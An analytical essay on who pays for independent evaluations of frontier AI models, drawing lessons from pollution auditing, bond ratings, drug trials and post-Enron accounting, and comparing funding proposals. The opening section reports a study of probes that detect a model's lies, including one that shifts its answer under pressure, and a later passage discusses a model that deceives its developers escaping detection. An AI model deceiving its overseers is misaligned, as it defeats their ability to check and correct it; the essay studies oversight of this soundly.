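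The auditors were much worse at recognising kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a model under pressure from a harmful request chose a different answer from its usual one, and the auditors of Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts of the original kind often made these results slightly worse, probably because the probe learned details specific to that kind of lie. An auditor that reported its score of 0.98 without mentioning this drop would badly mislead readers.

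### What funders can take from it

A donor that wants to know whether a released model treats groups of people differently can spend most of its money on queries and staff, because it doesn't need to pay for months of negotiation over access to the model's internals. Bias audits therefore suit academics with API credits.

Extra compute can't replace access if a developer might give auditors doctored answers, because more tokens don't help an auditor that sees only final predictions. A funder would then do better to support lawyers who can negotiate access, or a regulator with the power to demand it. A dishonest developer might fake the model's internals too, but faking several layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

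For lie detection, evaluators could ask for access to a single layer instead of the whole model. Developers might accept this more readily because they could provide it through an API without handing over the weights. It would still carry some risk, since researchers have worked out parts of a model's design from much less access. Funders should also pay for examples of many different kinds of lie, which would probably help more than another few thousand of the same kind.

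The experiment doesn't justify replacing an evaluator's access with a larger computing budget. "Compute" in this study meant a probe with at most 200,000 parameters, small enough to train on a laptop. A larger probe hardly helped where access mattered most, but Goyal and colleagues didn't test what an auditor could do with a bigger budget for running agents or reading transcripts, such as the $400,000 of tokens METR used in the Hugging Face investigation. Funders can therefore learn little from this result about that kind of spending.

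The simulated auditors had an advantage over real ones because the researchers knew the correct answers and could use them for training, whereas nobody can give an auditor of GPT-6 Astra a reliable list of its unprompted lies. When comparing combinations of resources, the team used the best of 64 runs as judged on the test data, which makes the auditors look somewhat better than a single run would. But a better method might score higher with the same resources. Two of the three tasks used classifiers with five inputs, and those results may not carry over to frontier models.

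None of the tasks measured a dangerous capability. For a hacking or biology test, evaluators often most need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and extra queries can't replace that. A funder could pay for a similar experiment that runs a hacking test on an open-weight model and varies the token budget, the number of days and whether the evaluator may retrain the model. GLM-5.2 would be suitable, and the evaluator wouldn't need Z.ai's permission.

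## What other industries show about inspectors paid by the inspected

No published experiment appears to have varied who pays an AI evaluator. Goyal and colleagues varied their auditors' access and resources, but those auditors were neural networks with no paying client. A real trial would need many comparable evaluations, but external evaluations are still few and cover very different subjects. The best available evidence comes from other industries in which companies have long paid their own inspectors.

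### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring its most polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions. The plants in this experiment chose and paid private firms to audit them. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all considered the results unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

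*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator's help at all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to auditors whose readings had been accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

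Near the end, the engineers rechecked a sample of plants in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid | Researchers assigned and paid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Overstatement of compliance, all pollutants (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

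The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. This is strong evidence that the terms of the work changed auditors' behaviour, and that the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that drop, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them.

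The experiment introduced the reforms together, so it can't show how much changing the payer achieved by itself. Auditors' reported pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that central payment without random assignment would still let plants shop for lenient auditors. A pooled fund for AI evaluation could fail in the same way if developers still chose their evaluators. The experiment also didn't test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

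Rechecks could matter as much as who pays. In the earlier invented example of a paid evaluation firm, softening a report was profitable unless the chance of exposure was above 6%. Rechecking 20% of reports, as in Gujarat, would deter the firm if a recheck caught softening more than 30% of the time.

Rechecking an AI evaluation is harder, though. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same chemicals at the same outlets, typically ten days after the auditor, and compared the readings with a legal limit. A second evaluator could rerun a hacking benchmark on the same version of a model if the developer allowed it, but no equivalent instrument exists for checking a judgement that a model probably isn't deceiving its developers.

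Random assignment also works best when inspectors are interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, whereas few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and developers would be reluctant to show their secrets to one picked by lottery. Where an inspector needs time to learn a client's systems, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Random assignment probably wouldn't improve frontier evaluations as much as it improved Gujarat's audits, because auditors there were making up readings on a large scale and there is no evidence that frontier evaluators do that.

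Governments have copied the reforms only in part. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, but four years later it still hadn't introduced the independent on-site rechecks. Two other states studied the model and changed nothing. India's 2025 national audit rules also assign auditors at random, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports, but they leave fees to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Nobody has measured how well random assignment works without rechecks, so these partial versions may achieve much less than the full reforms.

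### Bond ratings before and after a change of payer

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, used to sell their ratings to investors. Financial History (2015) explains that cheap photocopying helped investors use the ratings without paying, and that in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. An AI evaluator that tried to charge the users of its reports would have the same problem, because anyone can read a published report for free.

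The agencies didn't all switch at once, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978:

effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's) after July 1974 − (S&P − Moody's) before

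Subtracting Moody's rating from S&P's removes the effect of anything that influenced both agencies, such as a recession. S&P was stricter than Moody's while investors paid it, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues also found that ratings rose only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fee was high or the bond was of lower quality.

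Higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the same change and reports that after agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid. It suggests that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better private information. More recent evidence is mixed. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three agencies that issuers pay, including S&P and Fitch, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

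This disagreement matters for AI because evaluators often can't get the information they need without the developer's help. A firm paid by the developer could be more lenient than an outsider and still know more about the model. But developers can share information with evaluators without paying them, as METR's unpaid work shows, so access is a weak argument for having developers pay.

Researchers can judge a rating agency by checking which of its highly rated borrowers defaulted. AI evaluation has no good equivalent. An evaluator who underestimates a common problem, such as how easily users get past a model's safeguards, may be found out within weeks of release, but one who underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe could look accurate for years.

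### Company funding in medical research

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The review was for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
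|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Favorable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 studies with other funding had favorable results, about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate-quality and the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. The figure for harms is the closest match for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, but it is too imprecise to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

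The usual checks for bias didn't explain the pattern. Industry studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. A checklist for AI evaluations, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, could therefore miss bias in how evaluators describe their results.

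These comparisons don't prove that the money caused the favorable results, because companies may test better drugs. The same caution applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded alone, but in only one of three with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the alternatives in the trial, when its maker was the sponsor.

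Most of the effect seems to come from sponsors leaving some trials unpublished. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials account for between 50% and 90% of it, depending on how many there are. The trial features Oostrom could observe, such as dose and patients' age, explain almost none of it. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other transparency rules changed in the same period, so registration may not be the only cause.

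For AI, this suggests that control over publication deserves at least as much attention as fees. If evaluators publicly registered each project before it began, readers could at least count the reports that never appeared. Where a public entry would reveal an unreleased model, it could stay sealed until the model's release.

Drug trials also differ from AI evaluations in other ways. Researchers often test the same drug many times on a standard scale, which let Oostrom detect the effect of funding. But outsiders may get only a few days with an AI model before the next version replaces it. A drug company's preferred result is also clear, whereas an AI developer can have reasons to want either a high or a low score on a hacking test.

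### Financial auditing after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other services. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ended decades of self-regulation by the accounting profession.

The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, and can investigate and fine them. It inspects the largest firms every year. It gets most of its money from a levy on public companies, roughly in proportion to their market value.

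The act also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. A committee of directors independent of management must hire the auditor, and the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

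Under these rules, each company still chooses its auditor and pays the fee, while the levy pays for checks on auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but that Congress didn't adopt the idea. They wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

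The act's effects are hard to measure because it applied to all public companies and came with tougher criminal penalties and a requirement that executives certify their companies' accounts. It is more useful as a model of how to regulate paid inspectors than as evidence of how much regulation improves their reports.

Limits on other business are the easiest part to apply to AI. However, copying the act's list of banned services wouldn't resolve Accenture's conflict of interest, because its Claude business is with other companies. The SEC's separate restrictions on joint business between auditors and their clients are a closer match. A waiting period before evaluators take jobs at a developer would also help, but it would have to cover research jobs as well as senior executive ones.

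An oversight board would have a harder time policing AI evaluators than financial auditors. Auditors follow detailed standards, so an inspector can check their files to see whether they did the required work. Evaluators haven't agreed on how long or how intensively to test a model. Investors who lose money can sue a careless auditor, but it is unclear whether someone harmed by an AI system could successfully sue the organisation that tested it. A board might also hesitate to ban an evaluator when only a handful have the necessary skills. After Andersen's collapse, four large firms were left to audit most big American companies, and some kinds of AI testing have even fewer specialists.

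## Proposals for changing who pays

Most proposals for changing who pays for AI evaluations borrow from these industries. Five questions help compare them: who pays, who chooses the evaluator, who controls access to the model, who can publish, and whether funding would continue after a critical report. Ordinary contracts in which the developer pays do badly on most of these questions.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls access | Who can publish | How stable the money is |
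|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that hires evaluators | Developers, some donors | The fund | Developer | Not specified | Lasts while developers keep contributing |
| Professional rules for evaluators | Usually the developer | Developer | Developer | Evaluator, after limited redactions | Little change from now |
| Private verifiers with a government licence | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | The law requires access | Developer, with official review of redactions | Demand is steady, but a verifier can lose its client |
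| Compulsory liability insurance | Developer, through premiums | Insurer | Developer, which may pay more if it refuses | Insurer discloses its risk assessment | Lasts while the law requires cover |
| Public levy | Developers | Government agency | Developer, unless another law requires access | Agency | Depends on whether the agency can spend the levy directly |

### A fund that hires the evaluators

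Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose an AI Assessment Fund. It would be a pooled fund, meaning that several developers would pay in and a body that none of them controls alone would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies:

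$19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million

$100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

These are contributions per company, which they compare with the fees that large American companies pay their financial auditors. Six mid-range contributions would total about $180 million, more than twice the Institute for Progress's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI.

The contribution rule is based on capital spending, which pays for assets such as chips and data centres, so a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company would contribute very little. The cloud company might have to contribute because of its data centres, even if it trained no frontier model. Charging developers a share of their total computing costs, rented or owned, would be fairer.

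An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool their money. The fund would set entry requirements for evaluators, such as experience in red-teaming and good security, and would move them to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. But a voluntary fund's strongest sanction is probably expulsion, which would also end the company's contributions.

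The proposal doesn't solve the problem of access. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure technical arrangements for sharing a model, but a developer could still refuse access to the evaluator the fund picked. Developers could fix this by agreeing, when they join, to give access to any qualified evaluator the fund sends. Otherwise they would keep an informal veto over the choice, and the fund would be much less useful.

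Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The Forum announced that fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors, about half the size of Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI. The fund shows that competing developers can pool money for safety research, including work on new tests. But it gives research grants and doesn't assign evaluators to companies, so it hasn't shown that developers would let somebody else choose who examines an unreleased model.

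The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, initially managed the AI Safety Fund, but the Frontier Model Forum later took over. This arrangement may be harmless for research grants, but it would be a serious weakness in a fund that hired evaluators, because the Forum's members are the companies they would be evaluating.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both fund and accredit evaluators. Combining these would save some administrative work, but an evaluator that fell out with the clearinghouse could lose both its funding and its accreditation. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a more modest intermediary that would introduce evaluators to AI companies. That could help newcomers that no developer yet trusts, though developers would still choose their evaluators.

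### Rules that leave developers paying

Professional rules are quicker to introduce because they don't need a new source of funding. The AI Evaluator Forum published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

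An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer could be free of that developer's control and still be afraid to offend it. The disclosures therefore matter more than the ban on control, but AEF-1's checklist doesn't ask about past consulting work, former jobs or job talks. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who advised OpenAI on AI persuasion, contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

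AEF-1 is also weak on evaluators with ties to a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't bar it from the work. Such a tie could make an evaluator too harsh as easily as too lenient. American heart specialists follow a sensible rule when they write medical guidelines, which lets a panel member with a relevant tie to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar rule, Goodfire could run tests at OpenAI while another organisation wrote the conclusions.

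The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter proposes stronger conditions for embedded evaluators. They would have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and a direct line to the company's board. Developers could redact material only temporarily and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy or intellectual property. Each developer would also admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

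That last condition would strongly discourage evaluators from softening their findings, because they are less likely to leave out a serious problem if another team has seen the same evidence. It would also increase the cost, and the letter doesn't specify who should pay it. More than 200 people have signed the letter, all in a personal capacity, so it doesn't bind their employers.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, says auditing urgently needs an alternative to payment by the developer. In the meantime, it recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Disclosure would show whether an auditor owned shares in the developer, but it is weaker than a ban on owning them, which Anthropic says it applies to its own evaluators.

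Standard contract terms would probably help most. An evaluator that insists on its right to publish may lose the job to one that doesn't. If every developer had to offer the same publication rights, evaluators couldn't compete by giving them up. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron.

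The paper also recommends that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy. Developers would then pay for audits to win public contracts, and no legislature would need to create a new tax or agency. The requirement would have little effect on developers that sell mainly to consumers, or on models that a company uses only internally.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

Under another group of proposals, a government would set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. American bills call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance". Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

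The argument for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is that officials know less about frontier AI than the companies do, and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. Fathom wants adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk to be the one standard set in law, with licensed verifiers competing to find better ways of checking it. Verifiers could change their tests within weeks instead of waiting for a legislature to change a testing requirement, which might take years.

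States have begun to consider independent verification organizations (IVOs). Connecticut passed a law in 2026 for a pilot with up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a commission to study IVOs. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits.

Weil objects mainly to developers choosing and paying the verifiers. Suppose one verifier demands six months of safety work before certifying a developer, while another would certify it immediately. The developer has a reason to hire the second, and the first will have to relax its standards or lose business. Competition would reward leniency, as it seems to have done when bond issuers began paying for ratings. A legal shield makes this worse, because the developer gains more from the certificate than from reducing any risk the verifier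 overlooks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that an agency able to judge verifiers that well could do much of the verification itself. This goes a little too far, because the agency could pay a second verifier to repeat a sample of tests without warning, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. That takes far fewer experts than testing every model, although judgements about safeguards are harder to recheck.

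Fathom concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than it suits compulsory checks on catastrophic risk, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. With a single IVO, developers could not shop around for a lenient one, but they would have an even stronger reason to try to influence it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require the largest developers to use IVOs. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan showed no further action as of September. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

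The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate duties:

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the previous three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What the outsider checks | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework and the developer's practices control catastrophic risk adequately |
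| Who appoints the outsider | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | Developer may pay, but not according to the results | Not stated, presumably the developer |
| How often | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

The bill sets stricter financial rules for compliance auditors than for IVOs, although auditors have the simpler job. A developer can't hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't tie the auditor's fee to the findings. The section on IVOs contains neither rule. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that a new Commerce Department official would write within 180 days. That official would have to find that an IVO is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, so the final rules could be stricter than those for auditors, but they could also be weak. Congress could easily extend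 the ban on fees tied to findings to IVOs.

The section also doesn't require developers to rotate IVOs or stop them from replacing an IVO after a critical report. Congress could fix both problems by guaranteeing each IVO a single term of, say, three years. The bill would, however, have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and what threatens their independence.

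The bill is much stronger on access and publication. An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and a developer that refused could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for softer wording before officials saw it. The official could also order another assessment to check the findings, which would make it riskier for an IVO to be lenient.

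The developer would publish the report within 30 days and could redact trade secrets, but it would have to describe and justify its redactions. Federal or participating state officials could ask for a review of any redactions they considered too broad. The reviewing official could read the full text, whereas Parliament has been unable to read the full text of METR's report on Anthropic.

IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This immunity lowers *L* in the earlier calculation, which is what a firm loses if it is caught softening a report. But without some protection, small evaluators might refuse the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them. Congress could cap evaluators' liability instead of granting immunity, and keep them responsible for gross negligence.

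The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for frontier auditing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which gives Illinois's SB 315 as an example of the laws the bill targets. If the federal regulations were weak, states might have little power to make up for them.

### Insurers that lose money when they are wrong

Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, proposes using insurers instead of independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the risk itself or hire an evaluator. An insurer that underestimated the risk would pay more in claims than it expected, while an IVO that made the same mistake might lose only its reputation or licence.

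Insurers have funded safety testing before. Weil writes that fire insurers had to pay when buildings burned down, so they backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894. American car insurers still fund an institute that rates cars for safety. The Institute for Law and AI adds that an insurer profits from any reduction in risk after it sells a policy, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the customer.

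Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. A policy would cover the whole company for a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk after a big change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights. A developer could withhold information from an evaluator, but the insurer could charge more for the uncertainty.

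The insurance proposal handles the choice of evaluator better than the FRONTIER Act does. Developers could still shop for an insurer that asked few questions, but that insurer would be risking its own capital. The insurer would have nothing to pay if developers weren't legally liable for harm, so the plan depends on courts or legislatures making them liable.

It is weakest on the disasters that worry many evaluators most. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and that the developer's practices create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

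expected harm = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

expected claim = 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

The insurer would gain at most $1 million a year by removing a risk that costs society $1 billion a year. Raising the coverage limit would narrow the gap, but insurers have limited capital. Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover the worst cases and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. For larger losses, Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the liability or having the government cover part of the cost. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and be held accountable for false ones.

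Weil argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary claims, such as better security and containment, would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is convincing for stolen models and cyberattacks, but less so for a model that deceives its developers, because such a model might lead to no claims until it caused a disaster.

Pricing is another difficulty. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the customers' safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still didn't develop a way to verify customers' security. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses. They did, but an insurer that can't measure a risk may charge a higher premium, which doesn't by itself fund evaluations.

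*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers reduced harm, failed to reduce it, or made customers less careful by covering their losses. Trout works at the AI Underwriting Company and so has an interest in AI insurance, but the mixed record is a good reason not to rely on insurers alone. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers need independent verification before they can price frontier risks. Insurance and independent verification are compatible, since IVO reports could help insurers set premiums. Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to require insurance.

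### A levy on developers

A levy would raise money from developers without letting any of them withhold it. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each training run above a set size. The fee would rise with the amount of computing used, adjusted for more efficient methods. A government agency would collect it and fund risk modelling and safety research by independent experts. Computing is a better indicator of danger than sales, since a company can train a dangerous model before it earns anything. But the agency would have to measure that computing and keep adjusting the fee as methods improved.

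A levy on revenue would be easier to collect. Anthropic disclosed revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, and The Next Web reported $10 billion for OpenAI. If both companies kept up that pace for a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise:

($17 billion + $10 billion) × 4 × 0.0005 = $54 million a year

A levy of 0.05% would raise more than five times the most CAISI could receive from its fiscal 2026 appropriation, and twice the president's request for 2027. It would cover about two-thirds of the $84 million that the Institute for Progress wants, and a levy of 0.08% would cover all of it. Even if the companies passed the whole cost on to customers, the 0.05% levy would add one cent to a $20 subscription.

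The $54 million leaves out Google, Meta and other developers that earn most of their money elsewhere. Charging them on all their revenue would be hard to justify, and charging them only on AI revenue would start arguments about how much of an advertising or cloud business counts as AI. A levy based on AI development spending would avoid some of these problems. Coverage under the FRONTIER Act already depends on such spending, so the government would have a definition to work from.

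The FRONTIER Act would also charge large developers very small fees to cover the cost of a government register of their names, owners and contacts. Those fees couldn't pay for testing, but Congress could widen them to support CAISI or a pooled fund for outside evaluators.

The law would have to let CAISI spend the levy directly. Otherwise Congress could collect $54 million from developers and still appropriate only $10 million, or leave CAISI waiting for a late budget. Revenue can also fall sharply, so the levy would need a reserve or a minimum payment to keep evaluators employed when that happens.

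Under a levy, developers couldn't punish CAISI by withdrawing their money, but the White House could still press it to soften or withhold findings. A board whose members serve fixed terms could reduce that risk by choosing outside evaluators and publishing their reports. Neither CAISI nor the board could test an unreleased model without the developer's consent, so a levy would achieve more if developers also had a legal duty to provide access, like the one the European Commission can already enforce.
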